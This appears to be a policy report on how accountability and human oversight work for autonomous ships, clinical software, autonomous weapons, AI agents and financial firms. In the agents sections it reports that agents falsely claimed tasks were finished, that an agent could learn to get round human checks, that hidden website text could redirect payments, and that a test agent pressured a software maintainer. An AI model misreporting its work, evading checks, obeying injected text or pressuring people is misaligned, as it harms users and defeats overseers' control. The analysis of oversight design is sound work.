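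If the ship leaves the conditions it can handle, it should enter a planned "fallback state" that avoids harm to people, other ships and the environment. Losing the connection to shore can be a reason to enter this state. Simply stopping the engines would often be a poor choice, because a drifting cargo ship can block a busy channel or run aground. Logs should make it possible to reconstruct both human and automated decisions, but owners need to keep them for only 30 days, compared with at least six months under the AI Act.

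Read literally, the Code would require the master to be on board whenever other people are, even if they are survivors an uncrewed ship has picked up from a sinking yacht. The drafters probably did not intend this, because the chapter on rescue provides for survivors to communicate with the control centre.

### One master, several ships

The Code allows each ship only one master at a time, but does not prevent a master from commanding several ships. A control centre that runs several ships needs a separate manning document for each, and every government concerned must have approved its plan for sharing out the watches. If a centre with approval to control one ship adds a second, the regulator may need to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

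Suppose a master on shore is responsible for six uncrewed ships. Each ship has two situations a day that need the master's full attention for 30 minutes, such as a fishing fleet across its route or an engine fault. The twelve situations take six hours a day, so whoever is on duty is busy a quarter of the time. If the situations arise at random, about three of the twelve will begin while the master is dealing with another ship. The queueing formula used for the ambulance supervisor gives an average wait of 20 minutes in those three cases.

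Two ships approaching each other at 12 knots each close a gap of six nautical miles in 15 minutes, so a master who takes 20 minutes to become available would be five minutes too late to prevent a collision. The navigation system should already have turned the ship by then, and a sensible master would leave the engine fault to deal with the more urgent problem. Even so, it would be wrong to say that a master who was busy with another ship had ample time. Fog or a failed satellite link could also affect all six ships at once, and the Code treats abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms.

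The obvious solution is to let somebody else act for the master. The Code allows control centres to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation, but it has no separate rules on delegating the master's duties. The committee that adopted it decided such rules were unnecessary "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. An operator could therefore handle an emergency on one ship while the master, busy with another, remains responsible for both. That seems acceptable if the master chose a competent deputy and gave clear instructions, but unfair if the company assigned the master too many ships.

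The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that a mandatory version is expected by July 2030, in force from January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group ran out of time to plan how governments would collect evidence from using the voluntary Code, and left the task for the committee's December 2026 session. Governments could usefully collect evidence on how many ships one master can safely command.

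### Whether a clinician can check the recommendation

Under American law, whether a clinician can check software's advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates that software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the current test, which comes from a 2016 statute. Software stays outside the definition of a device if it meets all four criteria:

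- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain medical signals and patterns
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information
- it supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations
- it is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it

The FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by identifying its inputs and explaining in plain language how its makers developed and tested it. The agency also recommends showing the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. In one example that meets the criterion, the software lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient fits them. In another example, a list of depression treatments fails because the clinician cannot read the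 full studies behind the list or see which studies best match the patient.

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision also fails, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. Software that detects possible sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however well it explains its output. The agency intends not to enforce the device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but it intends to regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as "time critical".

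When the clinician cannot check the recommendation, the FDA regulates the software as a device and may review it before sale. The hospital can still use it if it meets the device rules. This makes sense, because if the doctor has no time to examine the reasoning, someone else should examine the product beforehand. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

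But the American test concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. Suppose a cancer doctor has 30 minutes with a patient, and the software recommends drugs based on five studies that each take 20 minutes to read. The doctor would need 100 minutes to read them all. The software could still pass if it supplies the studies and summarises them well, because the guidance assumes that the intended user has enough time and training. The FDA does warn against overloading clinicians with information and suggests that some developers may need to test their products with users. A doctor who looks only at the top recommendation may then be using software that the agency has not reviewed and the doctor has not checked.

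Reclassifying software as a device does not give the clinician more time. A doctor who receives a false sepsis alarm still has to decide within minutes whether to treat the patient, and the physicians in the intensive care experiment made errors even without time pressure. The FDA's approval process can reduce the number of false alarms, but a court could still ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable care.

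The clinician's role changes more when the software makes the decision itself. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and gives a screening result without a clinician having to interpret the images. It would make little sense to hold a family doctor responsible for a reading that the product was designed to make without them, but the doctor can fairly remain responsible for choosing suitable patients and arranging follow-up.

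### Human judgment and human control over weapons

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation.

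A commander can therefore exercise all the required judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the area, the time and the type of target. To support this, the directive requires training, realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The weapon should stay within the limits of time and place the commander intended, and if it cannot, it should stop or request further instructions. Anyone who authorises or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

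A commander's judgment before launch becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for enemy radar vehicles after surveillance shows no civilians nearby. If the drone finds a target after five minutes, the commander's information is probably still good. If it searches for two hours, a bus of refugees may have parked beside the radar. The commander could cancel the attack if the drone's video link was working, but not if the enemy had jammed it, even though the original decision was careful.

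Those who call for "meaningful human control" want the law to prevent that second situation. They usually want practical limits rather than the philosophical conditions of tracking and tracing. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and requirements for effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

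The American wording has an advantage in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 50 seconds after being detected 15 kilometres away. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has about eight seconds for each one. The ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each interception. The commander makes the more useful decision earlier, when judging whether civilian aircraft might enter the area. The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some human-supervised defensive systems that intercept such attacks. These systems leave people very little time to intervene, but the exemption is limited to local defence against objects rather than people.

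Supervision can still fail in this setting. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired. They had the authority to hold fire but little to base that decision on. The British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited what its crew knew about nearby aircraft.

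Criminal law is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates they should have controlled, but a weapon cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would generally have to prove that the commander used the weapon with the required knowledge or intent. A commander who knew the weapon could not tell soldiers from farmers might be convicted, but one misled by the manufacturer probably would not be.

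### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Drafts from 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the terms both camps use. This wording may help diplomats agree, but a commander would still need to know what it requires in practice, such as whether there must be a working video link.

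The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Its mandate required it to report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Any new protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it, and would take effect six months after the 20th acceptance. No such protocol can therefore be in force by the end of 2026, although the UN Secretary-General called in 2023 for a binding treaty by then. For now, commanders remain subject to the general law of war and their own countries' policies.

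Supporters of a treaty have more success in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to further consultations in New York. In a committee vote in November 2025, 156 countries supported another resolution and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. These resolutions show wide support for new rules but are not binding. Countries could negotiate a treaty faster outside the consensus process, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but those that develop the most advanced weapons might not join.

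### Why some professions keep more control

All four professions require training, but they differ in who can remove someone from the job, how long that person has to act and who investigates afterwards.

| Professional | Who controls the right to practise | Usual time to intervene | Who investigates a serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Aviation regulator | Seconds to minutes | An independent accident investigator |
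| Ship's master | Maritime regulator | Often minutes, sometimes longer | The ship's country of registration, with varying thoroughness |
| Clinician | Medical or nursing board | Seconds to weeks | Often the hospital, sometimes a regulator or court |
| Commander | The armed forces | Seconds to days | Usually the same armed forces |

A licence can help a professional resist pressure from an employer. International maritime law forbids shipowners to stop a master from taking any decision the master considers necessary for safety at sea, so a master can lawfully refuse to sail with a faulty navigation system. A military officer can refuse a clearly unlawful order, but has much less freedom to refuse a lawful one on the grounds that the software seems unreliable. A licence also makes the professional easier to punish, so licensing alone could leave a master in charge of six ships taking the blame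 for other people's failures.

Having more time to decide makes it easier to hold operators responsible, but it isn't the only factor. Pilots sometimes have only five seconds, less than many doctors or commanders have, yet they remain responsible because aviation rules prescribe a response they can practise. A ship's master has more time to exercise judgment, as long as the company doesn't use that time to give them more ships. Commanders also face an enemy who is trying to confuse the weapon and cut the link to it, so even a well-rehearsed response may fail.

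Investigation probably matters most over the long run. International aviation rules make preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation, so investigators look beyond the pilot to the aircraft's design, the manual and the pilot's training. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft and required changes to the software and pilot training. Reforms can follow military failures too, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a commander had any real choice.

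In the United States, hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers also have reporting duties. These rules do not cover software that the law does not count as a device because a clinician can check its advice. If clinicians often follow such advice without checking it, a hospital may record each mistake as one doctor's error, and nobody may notice that many other hospitals had the same problem.

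## Oversight of AI agents

An autopilot, a collision-warning system and a sepsis alarm each do one job, so the person overseeing them knows roughly what to expect. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal set by a person. It works out the many steps itself and carries them out using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's payment card.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted. But it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version did better in the office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

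A supervisor would probably have noticed the fish. The discounts are harder to catch, because each one might look like reasonable salesmanship and the loss only shows when someone adds them up. Mistakes are even harder to catch when the agent works quickly. An AI agent that buys supplies for a hotel group may contact six suppliers while the purchasing manager is still reading the first email. The manager may also not see what approving a request will lead to. "Order 40 towels from supplier B?" looks harmless, but supplier B's terms might commit the hotel to 40 towels every month.

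### When an agent is high-risk

The EU's AI Act does not define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

An agent's risk class therefore depends on what people use it for. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the same design mainly has to meet transparency rules if it summarises meetings, but is high-risk if it screens job applicants. The hotel's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, will not require anyone to watch its spending, even after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

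Many vendors sell general-purpose agents, which are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the vendor of a general-purpose agent must either restrict the agent's uses, both by contract and technically, or build it to the strictest standard the vendor can foresee it needing. The second option is expensive, so many vendors will presumably choose restrictions.

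### Who is the provider after a firm connects its own tools

An agent's purpose can change without anyone rewriting its software. AAIF, a foundation that supports open-source agent software, gives the example of a document summariser that a firm connects to its hiring records and asks to rank applicants. Suppose the hotel group connects its purchasing agent to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants for cleaning jobs. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so somebody must take on the provider's duties, including designing the system for human oversight.

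Article 25 of the Act makes a firm the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. The July 2026 amendments specify that this includes supplying technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Read together with the draft guidelines, this makes the hotel's position depend largely on how the vendor described its product:

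| How the vendor presented the agent | Provider of the system that ranks cleaners | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no consistent exclusion of recruitment | Probably the vendor | Meet the provider's duties |
| For purchasing only, with no warning against adapting it | The hotel group | Help the hotel group comply |
| For purchasing only, with a clear warning against high-risk adaptation | The hotel group | Nothing under this rule |

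The third outcome is harsh because the hotel gets the least help in the case where it knows the least about the software, but it is defensible because the hotel ignored a clear warning. In the first case, the hotel is normally only the deployer, though it could become the provider by putting its own name on the agent or substantially modifying it.

The company that trained the underlying model keeps its own separate duties. Connecting a tool does not make the hotel a model provider. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a firm becomes one by retraining a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train it originally.

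The roles become less clear when several firms each supply a part. One might provide the model, another the software that coordinates the steps, and a third the settings for a particular customer. Nannini and colleagues say that each firm may have to check separately whether it has become a provider. The number of systems can also be unclear, because an agent that delegates work to three specialist agents could count as one system or four. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to cover these cases.

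### The abilities that are hard to secure

Article 14(4) requires a high-risk system to let its overseers understand it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these requirements assume people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or undo its actions.

Understanding an agent is difficult partly because its behaviour can change after launch. It may build up a memory, or combine tools in ways nobody tested. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider that cannot trace these changes cannot legally sell a high-risk agent in the EU, because it could not show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. They wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so their argument now applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

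An agent's output is hard to interpret because it is often the agent's own account of its work. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The hotel manager should therefore check the agent's report of "order cancelled" against the supplier's confirmation.

Stopping an agent is easier than reversing what it has done. The hotel can block the payment card, but it can't unsend an email in which the agent told a supplier the hotel's maximum price. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone anticipated the event that should trigger it, and that a rollback requires a safe earlier state. A sudden stop can also cause harm. If the agent is stopped after cancelling the old laundry contract but before signing the new one, the hotel will soon run out of clean sheets.

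An instruction to the agent is not a reliable control either. If training rewarded the agent for getting round human checks, it might do so even when told not to. Nannini and colleagues therefore want firms to enforce limits outside the model. An agent that summarises email, for example, should be able to read messages but have no technical means of sending or deleting them. This approach is convincing because it works even when a fraudster manipulates the agent or the agent misunderstands an instruction.

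Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires too little of deployers. In their reading, providers must design oversight measures, but deployers do not clearly have to implement complex ones. This seems too pessimistic when the provider's instructions are specific, since deployers must follow them, but the criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague.

### One purchasing agent under three arrangements

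Suppose the hotel's agent places 50 orders a day, five days a week, and each order takes 12 steps. In nine of the steps, the agent only reads or drafts something, such as when it checks the stock or compares prices. In the other three, it emails the supplier, places the order and makes the payment.

If the manager has to approve every step, the agent sends 600 requests a day, or 3,000 a week. At 20 seconds each, the manager spends 16 hours and 40 minutes a week answering them. Twenty seconds is hardly enough to check a supplier's terms, and most of the requests are for harmless steps such as opening a price list. The manager will probably start approving requests without reading them, and answering them will still take up much of the time the hotel bought the agent to save.

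The hotel could instead require approval only for irreversible or costly steps. Suppose eight orders a day cost more than £500 and another four are cheaper but non-refundable. One approval covers both the order and its payment, so the manager handles 12 requests a day, or 60 a week. At three minutes each, these take three hours a week.

The number of approvals depends heavily on which actions the hotel treats as irreversible. Nannini and colleagues include emails to third parties, which would add 250 approvals a week. The hotel could avoid most of these by having the agent use fixed templates that cannot reveal a budget. Nannini and colleagues also propose that the software hold back only the steps that depend on a pending approval, so that an unanswered question about a £4,000 oven does not delay an order for soap.

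In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority adopted a rule of thumb that can help decide where to require approval. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The hotel's agent comes close to combining all three, because it reads suppliers' websites, holds bank details and makes payments. A fraudster could hide text on a website telling the agent to pay a different account. Requiring approval for every new payee, even for small sums, would address that risk.

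The third arrangement is anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea using the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent processes dozens of messages an hour, so approving each one would defeat its purpose. Instead, the leader writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask her. Later she reads the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the rules.

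A good human secretary would pick up many of these rules from coworkers and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent cannot reliably do this, so the leader has to spell out the broader aims behind the task. An agent can answer every journalist promptly and politely and still damage the research group by mentioning unpublished results.

For the hotel, the rules might be to use approved suppliers, spend no more than £2,000 a week with any one of them, and pay no more than 20% above the last price. The agent must request approval before it breaks a rule. Suppose it makes three requests a day, or 15 a week, and the manager takes three minutes to answer each one. On Friday the manager also inspects 25 of the week's 250 orders, at four minutes each, and spends half an hour revising the rules.

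| Arrangement | Approvals a week | Manager's time a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 3,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Irreversible or costly steps | 60 | 3 hours |
| Limits beforehand, inspection afterwards | 15, plus 25 orders inspected later | 2 hours 55 minutes |

Anticipatory oversight needs a quarter as many approvals as the selective arrangement but takes almost as long, because the work moves to the Friday session. A hotel that cancelled that session would save over two hours a week but lose its main way of finding out when the rules are wrong.

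The arrangements also catch different mistakes. Suppose that in one week the agent places six refundable £450 orders for curtains with one supplier, when a single £2,700 order would have earned a discount. Step-by-step approval shows the manager all 72 steps, scattered among 3,000 requests. The selective arrangement shows none of them, because every order is refundable and below £500. The supplier limit stops the agent at the fifth order, which would bring the total to £2,250.

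Limits work less well against problems nobody foresaw. If the agent places six orders for kettles without a safety certificate, and no rule mentions certificates, the Friday sample has about a 47% chance of including at least one of those orders. By then guests may be using the kettles. The hotel would probably do best to combine the second and third arrangements by requiring approval for large or irreversible orders, limiting weekly totals and inspecting orders regularly. Baum and colleagues also see limits as a complement to intervention, since the limits determine when the agent must ask.

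They also hold that whoever sets the limits is answerable for what the agent does within this arrangement, regardless of fault, because that person could have taken precautions. Being answerable here means owing an explanation, which is less than deserving blame. That seems fair to a manager who was free to set the limits, but not to one who only received them from head office.

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility may lie in a different place for each. In the hotel, the manager might have forgotten a rule about certificates, the vendor's software might have applied the £2,000 limit to each day, the agent might have got round the limit, or perhaps nobody did the Friday inspection. The hotel needs records of both the rules and the orders to tell which failure occurred. Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk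 that this kind of oversight gives an illusion of control, since a manager with four pages of rules may feel safe even if none of them covers kettles.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies currently build and deploy agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. Users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention to them, and people who hand work over to agents gradually lose the skills to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about earlier automation.

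Some of their evidence concerns agents directly. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other programmers have described supervising agents as stultifying. The evidence of lasting decline comes mostly from other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

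This evidence makes the argument plausible but does not prove it. Writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking an agent, and the study of programmers shows that they take shortcuts but doesn't show that they get worse over time. A better test would measure how many planted errors overseers catch before and after six months with an agent, and compare them with similar staff who did the work themselves.

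Mitchell and colleagues warn of a potential feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. This risk depends on the company treating approval as evidence of good work, so the company could reduce it by independently checking a sample of approved actions.

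The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that the fault lies in poor tools, which companies can improve. In the hotel, requiring approval only for costly steps, rather than every step, removes 98% of the requests without any change in the manager's abilities. The agent could also present a finished batch of orders together, which would make the six curtain orders easier to spot. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this and recommend both measures, but they answer that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that no screen can fix long shifts or a badly chosen overseer.

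Mitchell and colleagues' answer is strongest on the loss of skill. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Better tools may keep the hotel manager alert, but a manager who hasn't personally placed an order for two years may no longer notice that a kettle is suspiciously cheap. The hotel could have the manager place one day's orders by hand each month, which would take some time but also provide prices to compare with the agent's.

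They also recommend that the overseer should not benefit from the output. This is difficult with agents, because the person who gives the agent a task often approves its steps too. A manager waiting for new office chairs has a reason to approve the order quickly, so a colleague should approve it instead.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers agents in general, including those, like the hotel's, that the EU would not class as high-risk.

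The framework recommends that organisations assess the risks before deployment and limit the agent's tools, data and permissions. They should then require a person's approval at chosen points, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments or permanent deletions.

Under the framework, organisations should also train the people who approve an agent's actions to recognise common failures, give them requests they can readily understand, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. Users should know what the agent can do and maintain the basic skills of their job as it takes over routine work. Organisations should clearly divide responsibility, both internally and in their contracts with vendors.

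The advice on audits and skills goes beyond the text of Article 14, but the framework sets no maximum number of approvals per person and no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. A firm could hold one training session, run a yearly audit that only checks that someone clicked "approve", and say that it follows the framework. Because the framework is voluntary, only a customer, an insurer or another law could make the firm do more.

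### Who held which role in the UK test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a test in which an agent acted against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

Anthropic developed the model. The institute ran the test, so it was the operator in the ordinary sense. In the AI Act's terms, it would resemble a deployer, and also a provider if it assembled the agent for its own use, though this is only an analogy for a British security test. The overseer would be whoever at the institute had both the job of watching the run and the power to stop it. If nobody had both, the institute controlled the test as its operator but had no overseer.

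The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Whoever made those choices set the agent's limits beforehand, which is the main task in anticipatory oversight. If Anthropic supplied the model without safeguards and the institute connected it to the internet, each should explain its own choice rather than leave the whole explanation to an employee monitoring the test.

The test affected the project's maintainer, who had no role in it. The maintainer could act as a check on the agent by deciding whether to accept its contribution, but had not agreed to that job and could not switch the agent off.

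## Accountability of developers, firms and their managers

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, whoever turned off the safeguards and allowed internet access probably had more influence over the outcome than anyone watching the agent run. The main argument for placing accountability above the overseer is that the most important decisions often come before the overseer's shift begins. A named manager or the whole organisation should therefore answer for the system, regardless of who was watching.

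Financial regulators often hold a firm responsible for weak controls even when one of its employees made the original mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A warning had appeared on the screen, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through all the alerts. In 2024 Britain's two main financial regulators fined the firm £61.6 million for weak controls.

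### Who decides before release

Before a developer releases an AI model, people oversee it by deciding what to test, how much risk is acceptable and whether to release it at all, since there are no customers' cases to check yet. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), covers these decisions. Developers that sign the code agree to identify the "systemic" risks of their most advanced models, such as help with making chemical weapons, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

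Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for this work into four roles. In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to release a model next week, but the model gives usable help with making a nerve agent in 3 of 200 test attempts.

- **Risk ownership** means managing the risk and the response to any serious incident. The head of product, who wants the release, must also get the dangerous answers blocked.
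- **Support and monitoring** includes carrying out risk assessments. The chief risk officer might point out that, after only 200 attempts, the true rate of dangerous answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%.
- **Assurance** means checking whether the whole process is adequate. The head of internal audit finds out whether the team ran the tests it reported and tells the board.
- **Risk oversight** means supervising the company's risk management, not watching the model run. A committee of the board asks why the company set a release date before the tests were finished.

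A developer that divides the roles roughly this way is presumed to meet that part of the commitment, but it may choose another arrangement. Smaller companies can use simpler ones, such as giving risk oversight mainly to one board member.

The most useful rule bars the executive in charge of support and monitoring from also running research or product development. But Commitment 8 does not give that executive a veto, and the chief risk officer and the head of product may both report to a chief executive who wants the release. The head of internal audit can bypass the chief executive and report to the board, though perhaps not within a week.

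Commitment 8 also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers may need the same scarce chips as the researchers building the next model. Developers must also promote a healthy "risk culture". One sign of such a culture is staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on the four roles because they are the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying. It draws on legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to recommend priorities for implementing each part of the commitment, and it provides a detailed checklist for allocating the roles. One principle it applies is *effet utile*, interpreting a rule so that it has a practical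 effect. Under this principle, a developer could hardly comply by appointing a chief risk officer who has no staff and never sees the test results.

### Who the code covers

The chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The chapter would not normally cover a firm that builds a purchasing agent for hotels on somebody else's model.

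Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's guidance. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have legal duties under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code also informs how the Commission judges the alternatives these companies choose. Signing does not guarantee compliance. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives them a legal presumption of it.

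Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers do not have to disclose their choices about what counts as safe or when to stop testing. This is only partly true of companies that sign the code, because they must record key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The objection is stronger for companies that don't sign. It is also stronger when applied to public disclosure, since the public may see only a summary.

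Under the AI Act, the company itself can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these duties. Commitment 8 therefore identifies who inside the company should answer to the board, without making them personally liable to the regulator.

### The British regime for senior managers

British financial law lets regulators penalise individual managers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which senior bankers had often avoided penalties because nobody could show who was responsible for what. It now covers most regulated financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run it.

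Anyone taking a senior management role, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, needs a regulator's approval. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they answer for. After a failure, a manager will find it hard to claim that a listed area was somebody else's job.

If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take those steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that rule before it took effect.

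The case of Carlos Abarca shows what "reasonable steps" can mean when a manager depends on a technology supplier. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customer records to a new computer system in April 2018. Many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. A manager who buys an AI system for a bank should probably expect similar questions about what the supplier promised and how the bank checked it.

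The senior managers regime has no separate senior role for AI, so responsibility depends on which part of the business uses the system. In the discussion paper *DP5/22* (2022), the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether existing rules could cope with AI. According to the Bank's *FS2/23* (2023), respondents thought that firms' governance structures, and rules such as this regime, were sufficient. This is weak evidence because many respondents were financial firms, which would have had to follow any new rules, or their trade bodies.

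Managers may still not know what regulators expect of them. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, but Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that they reveal little about what the regulator expects. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has proposed 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). Until such guidance is settled, a manager may learn which steps were "reasonable" only after something has gone wrong.

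### Regulators' doubts about checking each output

In February 2026, financial firms and others in the industry told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as AI use grew (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board said that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They said firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before using AI.

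The officials' view fits the evidence that people catch errors unreliably, especially when they have only seconds to check each output. But a firm could also use it as an excuse to dismiss its reviewers and do nothing more than name an accountable manager. A manager responsible for the whole process still needs to know how often it goes wrong, which usually requires people to check at least a sample of outputs. For decisions such as refusing a loan, data protection law may also give the customer a right to human intervention, whichever manager is accountable.

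### A responsibility table for a trading system

Consider an invented London bank whose AI system buys and sells government bonds, placing 40,000 orders in a trading day of eight and a half hours. A trader would have less than a second to look at each order. The bank could divide responsibility like this:

| Question | Who does it | Senior manager who answers | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
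| Who may change it? | The model team, after an independent test | Head of markets | A record of every change, including the supplier's |
| Who watches it? | The trader on shift | Head of markets | Alerts, and a limit on the trader's other work |
| Who can stop it? | The trader or the risk desk, without asking permission | Chief risk officer | A stop control that staff test regularly |
| Who explains it to the regulator? | Compliance staff, with the model team | Chief operating officer | Records that let staff reconstruct any order |

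Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, argues that such responsibility maps must match who is technically able to change what. If the bank's supplier can update the model overnight, the head of markets answers for a change that nobody at the bank approved. The contract should therefore let the bank test and refuse an update before it goes live.

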